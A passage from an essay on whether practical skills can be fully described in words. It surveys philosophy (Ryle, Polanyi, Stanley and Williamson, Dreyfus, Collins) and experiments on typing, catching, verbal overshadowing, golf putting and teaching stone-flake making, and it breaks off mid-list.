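The sensor glove imagined earlier produced 2,000 numbers for one second of reaching. Written with three digits and a space each, they take up 8,000 characters, or about three pages. A robot hand with the same joints could repeat the movement from those pages, with errors only from the glove and the robot's motors. The pages contain only symbols, so the loss in ordinary narration can't be a limitation of symbols themselves.

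A person could do almost nothing with the same three pages. They contain all the angles, but people can't turn columns of numbers into finger movements at any useful speed. Music is similar. Browning and LeCun observe that reading a score is very different from hearing a recording, and different again from being able to play. A score leaves out much of how a pianist played, but a MIDI file, the standard format for electronic keyboards, records when each key went down and how fast, in up to 127 steps. An electronic piano can reproduce much of the performance from that file, though no pianist would want to read it as a list of numbers.

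Replaying a recorded movement doesn't give a robot the skill, though. If the mug is 3 cm to the left of where it was during the recording, the robot may close its fingers on air. To handle mugs that are wet or in new places, the robot needs a rule for how its movements should depend on what its cameras and touch sensors detect. Engineers can write that rule as a program, or train a neural network and store the rule as a long list of numbers. Either would fit in a text file, but a person who read the whole file would still not know how to catch a slipping mug.

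## Whether practical knowledge can be stated at all

Philosophers have argued about practical knowledge for eighty years, and it isn't always clear whether they mean that nobody can state a skill or that stating it doesn't help. A robot's rule for gripping mugs, stored in a text file, is a counterexample to the first claim but not the second.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle attacked the "intellectualist legend", his name for the idea that people act intelligently by consulting a truth and then acting on it. He thought that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. In his view, nobody could make a stupid player clever just by telling them a set of truths. As he put it, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". He also thought that people learn skills gradually but usually learn a fact all at once.

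His best-known argument is a regress, and philosophers still disagree about its exact form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a version with three premises:

- When someone does something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning something true or false, such as "the handle is the cool part".
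- To use their knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate it.

Ryle rejected the claim that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition, because he thought it led to a regress. Suppose a woman uses her knowledge of how to pick up a mug. If that knowledge consists in knowing a proposition, and using it requires contemplating the proposition, then she has to contemplate. But contemplating is also something she does, so she has to use her knowledge of how to contemplate, which requires contemplating another proposition, and so on. She would never reach the mug. Since people do pick up mugs, at least one of the argument's premises is false.

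Intellectualists accept that claim but reject another premise of the regress argument. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room may turn the knob and push automatically, using their knowledge that this opens the door without contemplating it. Other intellectualists say that only intentional actions require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If people can contemplate a fact without intending to, as a driver might when she sees a red light and brakes, then contemplating it takes no know-how and the regress stops.

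Ryle's supporters can drop the word "contemplate" and say only that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. But using know-how should then require further know-how, so Ryle would face the same regress. Brian Weatherson's version is harder to dismiss. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot when reversing is acting intelligently, even if she never intended to remember it. People can be good or bad at using the right fact at the right moment, and being good at it looks like know-how. Intellectualists can reply that her remembering is only evidence of what she knows, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and doesn't need more knowledge to guide it.

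Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that following written instructions is itself a skill, since the reader has to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If people needed instructions for every skill, they would need instructions for following instructions, and so on. They must therefore be able to use some skills without instructions.

This argument shows that instruction has to start from something the learner can already do, but it doesn't show that any particular skill is beyond description. Every skill could have an accurate description, as long as people can act without reading it first. Ryle's own claim was narrower still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that people need to grasp truths, or perform any special inner act, to act intelligently.

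### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, dealt more directly with what people can tell each other. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and he later put this in its better-known form: we can know more than we can tell. His favourite example is riding a bicycle. Cyclists may not know how they keep their balance, or may be quite wrong about it, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi argued that they must also know how to coordinate the muscular movements involved, even though they can't say what these are.

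Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. Someone using a stick to feel their way in the dark at first notices the jerks against their palm. With practice, they still rely on the jerks but attend to what they feel the tip touching. He thought a cyclist relies on muscular movements in the same way, and that people often can't identify what they rely on.

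The rule for staying upright is no secret. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives it as a proportion. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Gravity pulls a leaning bicycle further over, while steering into the lean brings the wheels back under the rider. For small angles, the two effects balance when:

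radius = speed² ÷ (g × angle)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and the angle is in radians. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second who tips 5 degrees to the left has to steer left along a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Tipping 10 degrees requires a radius of about 15 metres, and tipping 5 degrees at half the speed requires about 7 metres.

Polanyi calls knowledge of the rule for balancing a bicycle "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". To apply the rule explicitly, a beginner would have to estimate the speed and the angle, do the division and turn the handlebars by the right amount before falling.

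Cyclists may not follow this formula even tacitly, and the bicycle does some of the steering for them. Physics Today's *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding* suggests pushing a bicycle along with one hand on the seat. When the bicycle leans, its front wheel turns towards the lean by itself, which is also how a riderless bicycle stays up. When blindfolded people rode a bicycle without this self-steering, their handlebar movements mostly matched how fast the bicycle was tipping, after a short delay. A better description of the skill might therefore leave out the radius of the curve, though it would probably help a beginner no more than Polanyi's formula does.

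Polanyi argues that people can teach each other to ride bicycles without being able to put everything they know into words. He says the teaching works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher didn't say. He compares this with defining a word by pointing at an example, where the listener also has to work out what the speaker means.

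The comparison weakens Polanyi's cycling example. If even the word "mug" depends on something the speaker can't tell, then cycling isn't special. Polanyi accepts this and concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. He may be right, but the argument about picking up a mug needs a difference between skills and other knowledge. If every sentence relies on something untold, that reliance doesn't distinguish a sentence about picking up mugs from one about income tax.

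Polanyi also accepted that people can later identify what they couldn't report at the time. In experiments he cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shock but couldn't correctly say which syllables it followed. Once they had identified those syllables, they could observe them like any others, and in one experiment some people deliberately avoided the shocks. He writes that motion studies can also identify some of the movements in a skill, but his point is that people could make those movements before anyone had studied them. This supports premise 1, that skilled action uses information the agent can't report, but it doesn't show that the information can't be put into words.

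### Knowing how as knowing a fact

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked. They began with the grammar of sentences about knowledge. Someone who knows where to see a film knows a fact that answers the question "Where can I see a film?", and they saw no reason to treat "how" differently. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, illustrates their account with Tiffany, who knows how to make an espresso. Tiffany knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to make an espresso. She doesn't have to be able to describe that way, because she can think of it as "this way".

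The grammatical argument is less convincing in other languages. Italians say *Maria sa nuotare*, literally "Maria knows to swim". Stanley replies that the Italian sentence contains an unspoken "how". But Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, and speakers never use it with a question or a "that" clause.

There is also an obvious counterexample, in which a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. The beginner now knows that this is a way for them to swim, but may still not know how to swim. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) has a similar example from football, where a player may know that they should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score.

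Stanley and Williamson answer that people can know the same fact under different "modes of presentation", or ways of thinking about it. Suppose John mistakes a mirror for a window and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. The man is John himself, but he believes only that *that man's* trousers are on fire, not that *his own* are. Similarly, the beginner at the pool knows the fact about swimming from watching someone swim. To know how to swim, they would have to know that same fact under a *practical* mode of presentation.

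Many philosophers find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure. John Koethe suspected that it is just knowing how under another name. Noë (2005) rejected the whole theory in *Against intellectualism*, writing that Stanley and Williamson propose that all knowing how is knowledge of facts but give "no reason to take that proposal seriously." Stanley later considered doing without practical modes of presentation. Perhaps a beginner knows only how they could swim after training, while a swimmer knows how they can swim in their present physical state. In Ephraim Glick's example against this suggestion, a good swimmer loses her memory of how she swims, although her body hasn't changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim now. She believes it, but she would still sink if she tried to swim.

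Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing it with a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that a particular machine can already perform. On her view, a person thinks of a task practically if they represent it through instructions they can execute. This would explain why the same words can be enough for one listener and useless to another. Most adults can follow "pick it up by the handle" as a single step, but a baby can't follow it at all.

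So even if Stanley and Williamson are right, hearing the sentence "this is how" does not give a beginner the skill. The beginner understood and believed a true sentence, but still lacks the practical way of thinking about the fact it states, and will have to get into the water to acquire it. Stanley (2011) accepts something close to this in *Know How*, where he maintains that people learn to swim by learning facts about swimming, but that some ways of thinking "cannot be acquired by mere description". He and Ryle disagree about what kind of knowledge a swimmer has, but neither expects anyone to get it just by reading a book.

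### The ski instructor and the pianist

If knowing how is knowing a fact, people should sometimes know how to do things they can't do. The usual example is a ski instructor called Pat. He has taught complicated stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. When researchers described him to 190 people, 81 per cent said both that he knows how to perform the stunts and that he is unable to.

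Barker argues that the example doesn't help Stanley and Williamson. "Pat knows how to do the stunt" can mean that he knows how one does it, or that he knows how he himself could do it. Their theory is about a person's knowledge of how they themselves could act, but Pat's students need only the general kind of knowledge. If only broken skis are stopping him, he still has the ability. If severe arthritis is stopping him, it is doubtful that he knows any way for *him* to do the stunt.

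A pianist who loses her arms in a car accident seems to be a better example, because she certainly once knew how to play. Intellectualists say she still knows how to play but has lost the ability to do so. Their opponents say she keeps a general ability and lacks only the means to use it, like a pianist without a piano.

It is hard to say what she keeps. She could presumably still tell a student which fingering to use in a difficult passage, but if surgeons could give her new arms, she might have to practise for years before she could play it herself. Ian Waterman's case is similar, except that he kept his hands and lost the feeling in them. Just after his illness he could probably still have said, correctly, "pick it up by the handle", but he had to learn to grasp again. An intellectualist could say that he kept the fact and lost the practical way of thinking about it. That reply makes Koethe's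 suspicion hard to dismiss, because what Waterman lost looks like the skill itself.

Pat is the more useful example for the question about language. He can say things that help people do what he can't, so someone who doesn't have the skill can still pass on at least part of it, although his students could already ski.

Both sides agree that being able to do something isn't enough for knowing how to do it. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand her tapping on the cigarette packet, which she doesn't notice she's doing. Susie reliably annoys Joe, but she doesn't know how to annoy him because she can't do it on purpose.

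The corrections people make when a mug slips are a little like Susie's tapping. Johansson and Westling's volunteers made such corrections too quickly to have intended them, and rarely noticed the slip. A later theory that Stanley developed with the neuroscientist John Krakauer allows for such corrections. As Protevi (2016) summarises it, a skill requires both knowledge and "acuity", which is precision in carrying out the chosen action. Acuity need not involve knowing any proposition. If the corrections are only acuity, people who can't describe them aren't failing to state something they know. Polanyi would disagree, because he counted the muscular movements among the things a cyclist knows.

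If Stanley and Krakauer are right, the grip corrections missing from a narration may not be part of understanding, just as good eyesight isn't.

### Experts without rules

Hubert Dreyfus thought philosophers overlook how little experts think about what they are doing. A beginner learning to drive may follow a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the car, without consulting any rule. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. He argued that experts at their best respond directly to what the situation calls for, and that an expert who has to explain what they did may fall back on the rules they learned as a beginner. Their explanation could then be clear without describing the skill.

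John McDowell replied that concepts can be at work in an action without the person stopping to apply them. Suppose a woman catches a frisbee without thinking. If someone asks what she was doing, she can say that she was catching it, and perhaps why. In McDowell's view, her answer puts into words something that already made her movement the action it was, rather than something she invents afterwards. He holds this even if a dog could catch the frisbee with similar movements. *Troubles with anti-intellectualism* makes a related criticism, arguing that Dreyfus shares his opponents' assumption that people use concepts only when they make explicit judgements.

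McDowell seems right about what the woman was doing and why. But "I was catching it" is about as informative as "I picked it up by the handle". It leaves out how she turned her wrist, and she may have no better way to think of that than "like this". Dreyfus could accept that she can name the action but still say she can't describe how she adjusted her hand to the frisbee's flight.

### Can people say whatever they mean?

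John Searle's principle of expressibility is that "whatever can be meant can be said". The philosopher Jerrold Katz similarly held that every natural language has a sentence for every thought, though the sentence may be very long.

Both principles are about thoughts and meanings, so neither implies that people can describe everything they do. The volunteers who tightened their grip on a slipping object didn't mean anything by it. Even if Searle is right about language, the volunteers would still have nothing to say about the correction.

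Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary is a harder test. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen, she has learned every physical fact about colour and how people see it. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

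If Mary learns a new fact, it is one she had not learned from all those books. She might say, "So this is what red looks like." That arguably satisfies Searle, since she has said what she means. But a colleague still in the room would learn very little from it.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities rather than learning a fact. She can now recognise red when she sees it, remember it and imagine it. On this view, Mary already knew every fact about red from her books but couldn't imagine the colour, just as a person can know the formula for balancing a bicycle and still fall off.

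This reply, known as the ability hypothesis, relies on Ryle's distinction. If Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how is knowing a fact, then Mary seems to learn a fact after all. Cath (2008) argues that Lewis and Nemirow's supporters can restate their view to avoid this conflict. They could say, for instance, that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new, practical way.

Raffman's work on memory for colours suggests another objection. Someone looking at an exact shade of red knows what it is like to see that shade, but a minute later they may be unable to pick it out or imagine it exactly. They seem to have the knowledge without the abilities. Lewis and Nemirow might answer that the person has the abilities while looking, though it is odd to speak of remembering or imagining a colour while seeing it. The ability hypothesis therefore explains knowing what it is like to see red better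 than it explains knowing what it is like to see one exact shade of red.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks that people have used Polanyi's word "tacit" for several different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. A summary of his book from Chicago Reference explains the terms:

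- Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things people's bodies can do but they can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language.

A guest having coffee at a friend's house may need all three kinds of tacit knowledge. The friend once glued the handle back onto one of her mugs and never lifts it by the handle, but she forgot to tell him. Her knowledge is relational, and she could pass it on in one sentence. The guest's grip, which tightens if the mug starts to slip, depends on somatic knowledge. He needs collective knowledge to know which mugs a guest may take, and that it is polite to pass someone a hot mug with the handle towards them.

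Riding a bicycle is similar. The right saddle height for a particular rider would be relational knowledge if nobody had written it down, and balancing is somatic knowledge. Riding in traffic also requires collective knowledge. A cyclist has to judge, for example, whether a driver who slows down is letting them go first, and drivers in another city may have different habits. Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, quotes Collins as saying that Polanyi missed this part of cycling.

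Collins regards collective knowledge as the only real mystery of the three, because people can't describe it and don't know in detail how they acquire it. Parts of it are easy to state, such as the rule about passing a hot mug. But no individual decides the rules, and they keep changing. A complete list would soon be outdated, and readers would still have to judge which rule applied to a new situation.

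He finds somatic knowledge less mysterious. A 2011 blog post, *Breaking News*, quotes his comment that no human can ride a bicycle by using Polanyi's formula, but a robot with much faster reactions might. The post explains that the human body is the obstacle, at least under normal gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a bicycle would take about two and a half times as long to fall over, so a quick-thinking beginner might find the formula slightly more useful.

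So someone can state how to balance on a bicycle, and a listener still can't do it. "Lossy channel" is a misleading description of the problem, because a beginner who received every symbol of Polanyi's formula by telegram would still fall off.

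## What performers say about their own skill

Polanyi thought cyclists may be quite wrong about how they keep their balance. Psychologists have since compared what people say about a skill with what they do, and two of the clearest cases are typing and catching a ball. They have also tested whether describing a skill makes a person worse at it, as many athletes suspect.

### Typing without knowing where the keys are

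In the first experiment of *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013), 100 people took a typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. In the typing test they averaged 72 words a minute, or about six keys a second, and hit 94 per cent of the keys correctly. On the blank keyboard they placed an average of only 15 letters correctly, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013). They had only about three seconds per letter, but they had just been finding six letters a second while typing. When the researchers asked about one key at a time, people got 79 per cent right, still well below their typing accuracy.

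Filling in a blank keyboard requires no spatial vocabulary, so the imprecision of spatial words can't explain the typists' mistakes. It can't explain DF's failure to turn a card to match a slot either, because that task also required no words.

Psychologists have generally assumed that people learn a skill like typing consciously and lose track of the details as it becomes automatic. To test this, Snyder and colleagues gave 24 skilled typists a two-hour course on the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. Afterwards the typists could place 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, about as many as on the standard one they had used for years. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, concluded that typists never consciously learn the layout. But 17 letters is a fair number after two hours, and Logan remembers typing classes in which pupils began by memorising the keyboard, so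 the result may depend on how people learn to type today.

Typists who can't recall where a key is can also find out by typing it and noticing where the finger goes. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), people judged the direction from one letter to another on a keyboard. Those who only imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than both those who looked at one and those who typed the two letters first.

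### What catchers think their eyes do

Someone catching a ball thrown straight at them has to decide whether to stand still, run forward or run back. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, explain that people do this by using the angle of their gaze above the horizontal as they watch the ball:

tan(gaze angle) = height of the ball above the eye ÷ horizontal distance to the ball

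If a ball is going to reach the catcher at eye level, the catcher's gaze angle rises throughout the flight, even while the ball is falling, because the ball's distance shrinks proportionally faster than its height. For a ball thrown from eye level at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance, the gaze angle is about 27 degrees when the ball is at its highest, 37 degrees three-quarters of the way through the flight and 45 degrees at the end. If the catcher's gaze starts to drop, the ball will land short. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go overhead. A catcher who runs so that the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly, will meet the ball without working out where it will land.

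Hardly anyone knows that they use the angle of their gaze to decide which way to run for a catch. Reed and his co-authors first asked 18 people, all of whom considered themselves above average at ball games, how they decided which way to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, and he got the details wrong. Some of the others put it down to "experience". The rest said they used the highest point of the ball's flight, which can't be right, because catchers start running before the ball gets there and can't tell from their own viewpoint when it does.

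The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to another group and asked them to imagine five throws. Their descriptions scored as high as 98 per cent for some throws they could not catch at eye level, but only 28 per cent for the one they could. For that throw, most said their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does. People were just as confident about this throw as about the others.

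In the last experiment, nine people caught balls while paying attention to their gaze. After each throw, they chose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch nearest to eye level, only one person chose correctly. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, which is a small mistake, since it rises slowly near the end. The other two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment, although a camera had recorded it rising.

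The theory's main proponents helped write the paper, and catchers may turn out to use some related cue instead. Even then, people would still have been wrong about which way their eyes had moved, although the correct description was on the list and "up" and "down" are easy words. This supports premise 1, that skilled action uses information the agent can't report, more strongly than most of the vision experiments do. The mistaken belief also doesn't seem to affect catching, since anyone who ran so as to make their gaze go up and then down would miss the ball.

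### Remembering a round of golf

Performers usually describe an action after it is over, so they may forget what they were aware of at the time. Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015), in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, asked six experienced golfers to play six holes and say what they were thinking, and why, before and after each shot. The researchers then interviewed them about two holes ten minutes later, two more after a day and the last two after two days.

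Only about 40 per cent of what the golfers mentioned was the same in the account they gave while playing and the one they gave afterwards, and the overlap was as low after ten minutes as after two days. While playing, they talked more about the score and about preparations such as practice swings and choosing a target. Some of the mismatch could come from the method, because the two researchers who sorted the remarks into categories agreed on only 71 per cent of a sample. Nobody could check either account against what the golfers had been thinking.

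Famous athletes have reported even less. Minds Online, a philosophy site, quotes the basketball player Larry Bird as saying that he had often passed the ball without realising it until a moment later. The American football player Walter Payton said of his moves, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it". The site calls this "expertise-induced amnesia", although Bird did notice his passes a moment later. McDowell could add that Bird knew his action was a pass.

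### Describing a face

Evidence that describing can do harm first came from research on faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a bank robbery. Everyone then read for 20 minutes, after which half spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face and the others did an unrelated task. All of them then tried to pick him out from eight photographs. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) reports that 38 per cent of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64 per cent of those who had not.

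Schooler and Engstler-Schooler coined the term "verbal overshadowing," which now covers any drop in recognition or performance after someone describes something that is hard to put into words.

Later researchers often found a smaller effect or none, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, had many laboratories repeat the experiment to a plan fixed in advance. In the first round, people described the robber straight after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later. Describing him reduced correct choices by only 4 percentage points. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, recalls that he had checked the plan without noticing that the 20-minute wait was in the wrong place. In a second round with the original timing, people waited, described the robber and saw the photographs immediately afterwards, and the reduction was 16 points. The effect is therefore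 real, but it is smaller than the original 25 points or so and depends heavily on timing.

The people who had described the robber more often said that he wasn't in the lineup, but they didn't pick the wrong man more often, so they may just have become more cautious. To tell caution from a worse memory, researchers also need lineups without the robber, which neither the original study nor the replication had. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added them in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. Of the people who described the robber immediately, 52 per cent later identified him, compared with 49 per cent of those who had not described him, and they were no worse at telling him from innocent men. People who described him after 20 minutes were worse at this, and their descriptions had proportionally fewer features that would distinguish him and more that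 would fit many men.

*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports overshadowing with a different set of images, so the effect isn't limited to one video. But describing a face can also improve memory for it. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, review experiments in which people describe each face in a series as soon as it disappears and later recognise those faces better than others. They conclude from earlier research that describing a face is most likely to help when people do it soon after seeing the face and well before the test.

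It is less clear which of these two delays matters more, because the large replication changed both at once. The database Loterre lists a 2022 replication by Marmurek and colleagues. According to its title, the delay before describing makes no difference if the test comes straight after the description.

### Describing a putt

In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson looked for the same effect in golf putting. *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012) describes their experiment. Eighty golfers putted from 183 cm until they had holed three balls in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing what they remembered of their putting, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. Everyone then putted until they had again holed three in a row. Among the 40 better players, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who hadn't. Describing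 made no significant difference among the 40 weaker players.

Even the better players averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, where par is usually about 36, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a top golfer.

Flegal and Anderson proposed that declarative memory, which people can report, competes with procedural memory, which is evident only in performance. Beginners depend more on declarative memory, and practised players more on procedural memory. If describing a putt temporarily interferes with procedural memory, it should therefore harm practised players' putting the most.

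Chauvel and colleagues tested this on 80 people who had never played golf. Half started 25 cm from the hole and gradually moved back to a metre. They rarely missed, so they had little reason to form theories about technique. The others started at 225 cm and moved in to 150 cm, missing about half their putts. People who miss a lot tend to try out rules for improving, and so build up declarative knowledge.

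After 160 putts, half of each group wrote for three minutes about what they had been paying attention to, while the rest did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 cm. The table shows the average number of balls they holed out of 40:

| How they had learned | What they did next | Last practice block | Test at 125 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Word puzzles | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Few errors | Description | 30.4 | 27.8 |
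| Many errors | Word puzzles | 24.8 | 30.5 |
| Many errors | Description | 26.3 | 28.8 |

The test was harder than the last practice block for those who had learned with few errors, and easier for those who had learned with many. Describing had a significant cost only for the second group, who improved by 2.5 putts instead of more than five. Chauvel and colleagues concluded that describing a skill alters declarative knowledge but leaves procedural knowledge alone. That is the opposite of what the idea of two competing memories predicts. (The later fencing paper reports this result the wrong way round, though it shares two authors with the golf study.)

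These data are too weak to settle the matter. In the test, describing was associated with 1.7 fewer successful putts among people who had learned with many errors, and 1.1 fewer among the others. The effect of describing did not differ significantly between the two groups when the researchers allowed for distance, and the overall effect fell just short of significance. The results give no sign that writing about their putting helped beginners, although under French law, high-school pupils are expected to acquire verbal knowledge of the skills they learn in physical education.

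### When talking does no harm

In Whitehead's other experiment, thirty skilled golfers and thirty novices each took 30 putts from three metres. Some said what they were thinking before and after each putt, some also explained their thoughts, and some putted in silence. The skilled players holed an average of 12.3 putts when they said their thoughts, 11.2 when they also explained them and 9.4 in silence. The novices averaged 6.6, 7.3 and 3.7. The differences between talking and silence were not statistically significant, and there were only ten people at each skill level in each condition, but there was no sign in the averages that talking harmed performance.

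These results don't necessarily conflict with Flegal and Anderson's. Whitehead's golfers didn't speak during the stroke, and the skilled ones talked mainly about planning the next putt or judging the last one, with little about technique, such as how to hold their arms. Flegal and Anderson's golfers had to describe their own actions in detail.

In *Efficacy of Verbally Describing One's Own Body Movement in Motor Skill Acquisition* (Kawasaki, Kono and Tozawa, 2019), describing a movement seems to have helped people improve at it. Thirty-six young adults practised rotating two wooden balls in the left hand for five minutes. Half of them then spent two minutes explaining aloud how to do it, while the others read a magazine aloud. The next day, the group that had explained the movement managed 21.0 rotations a minute, up from 11.5 at the start, while the others managed 14.7, up from 12.7. The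 group that had explained it also dropped the balls less often.

Both this study and Chauvel's tested beginners, so experience alone can't explain why the results differ. The questions may help explain it. Kawasaki and his co-authors asked for tips on rotating the balls successfully, which encourages people to pick out what worked. Chauvel's beginners had to recall everything they had attended to over 160 putts, including whatever had made them miss. Also, Kawasaki's other group read a magazine and had no reason to think about the balls, so thinking about the task without putting it into words might have helped just as much. Kawasaki and his co-authors believe the describers benefited partly from imagining the movement.

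The fencing study compared three levels of experience. Ninety-two people watched videos of fencing sequences lasting about three seconds, then either wrote a description for five minutes or did a word puzzle, and finally tried to pick out the original from three variations. Describing the sequence raised novices' accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent but lowered that of recreational fencers from 93 to 81 per cent. Experts scored about 97 per cent either way. Participants did not fence, so the study tested their memory for other people's movements.

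A study of wine tasting by Joseph Melcher and Schooler had a similar result. Describing a wine made regular drinkers worse at recognising it later, but not novices or experts. Melcher and Schooler suggest that describing impairs recognition when people can perceive much more than they can put into words. Novices perceive little and have few words, while experts have learned to name what they perceive. Melcher and Schooler later trained some people to recognise mushrooms by sight and gave others a lecture on the parts of a mushroom instead. Describing a mushroom then made the people trained by sight worse at recognising it, while those who had attended the lecture got better.

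If that is right, people may find a skill hardest to describe midway through learning it, and they can later gain the words for it. But experts scored close to perfect on the fencing test, which left little room for describing to make a difference either way. The test also required no movement, so it doesn't show whether experts can find words for what their hands do.

### Why describing might do harm

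One explanation of verbal overshadowing, called recoding interference, is that people's words change their memory. Someone who writes that a robber had a long nose may later remember a nose longer than the real one. On this account, the speaker loses information as well as the listener, because the poorer verbal version partly replaces the original memory. Christian Meissner and colleagues found that people did worse at recognising a face if they had to write as much as possible about it, and better if the researchers warned them not to guess.

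Other researchers think the memory survives but people approach it in the wrong way. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but describing one makes them concentrate on separate features, and they may still be doing this when they see the photographs. This would explain why describing a different face, such as a parent's, can also make people worse at recognising the robber, and why most of the harm disappears if they wait 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research favours this explanation.

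Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, defend the first explanation, recoding interference, with a neural network. They made 64 faces by combining four kinds of eyes, four noses and four mouths, but gave the network only two verbal labels for each feature, so a complete description fitted eight faces and carried 3 of the 6 bits needed to identify one. After describing a face, the network reproduced the image less accurately. It also became worse at recognising a face after describing a different one, which critics had thought recoding interference couldn't explain. The model shows that recoding interference could cause these effects, but not that it does so in people.

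Describing a face can make it harder to recognize later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found this effect in 70 people but not in 61 others who cannot form mental images. Describing a face may impair recognition by distorting a mental image, but people without such images may also approach the task differently.

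For movement, the main explanation is Rich Masters's 1992 theory of reinvestment. As Whitehead and co-authors explain it, beginners control a movement step by step, using rules they can state. With practice, the steps merge into one smooth action that needs little attention. A performer who consciously applies the rules again breaks the action back into steps, which slows it and leaves more room for error between them.

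This fits Flegal and Anderson's better golfers, who had a smooth action to disrupt. It also fits the skilled players who talked about their plans without losing accuracy, because they weren't giving themselves instructions about technique. In another experiment, people learned a topspin shot in table tennis either from rules or from an analogy. Masters and a colleague then told them to try not to think about the rules for the shot, which tends to make people think about them. Those who had learned from rules played worse, while those who had learned from the analogy did not.

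Chauvel's beginners fit this explanation less well. Those who had missed a lot did have rules to go back to, but after only 160 putts they are unlikely to have had much of an automatic action to disrupt. No one seems to have repeated the golf experiments on a scale close to that of the face replication, which involved 31 laboratories in its first round alone.

According to reinvestment theory, skilled performance suffers when a person tries to control the movement consciously, which she can do without saying a word. Describing the slope of the green at length therefore shouldn't hurt a golfer's putting, but silently thinking about her wrists may. In Flegal and Anderson's experiment, golfers either described their own actions or did something unrelated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of putting the stroke into words from the effect of thinking about it.

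## Teaching a skill by words, gesture and practice

Describing a skill may help or harm someone who already has it, but Premise 4 concerns someone who doesn't have it yet. According to this premise, a description leaves out the part of a skill needed to perform it, so a learner given a description instead of practice should be unable to perform. An ordinary lesson can't test this, because the teacher talks, demonstrates and lets the pupil try within a few minutes. Among the researchers who have tried to separate these methods, two teams used a very old skill.

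### Learning to strike stone flakes

From about 2.5 million years ago, human ancestors made cutting tools by striking sharp flakes off a lump of stone, the core, with a hammerstone. The blow has to land close to the edge of the core, where the angle of the edge is suitable. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had 184 university students learn to do this. They wanted to know whether a reliance on stone tools could have favoured the evolution of teaching and language.

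Each student had five minutes to learn, then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one piece of flint. Each then served as tutor to the next student, in chains that began with a trained experimenter. There were five conditions, and each added something to the one before:

- Reverse engineering: the pupil had a core and hammerstone to practise with, and saw the tutor's finished flakes but not the tutor.
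- Imitation or emulation: the pupil also watched the tutor making flakes.
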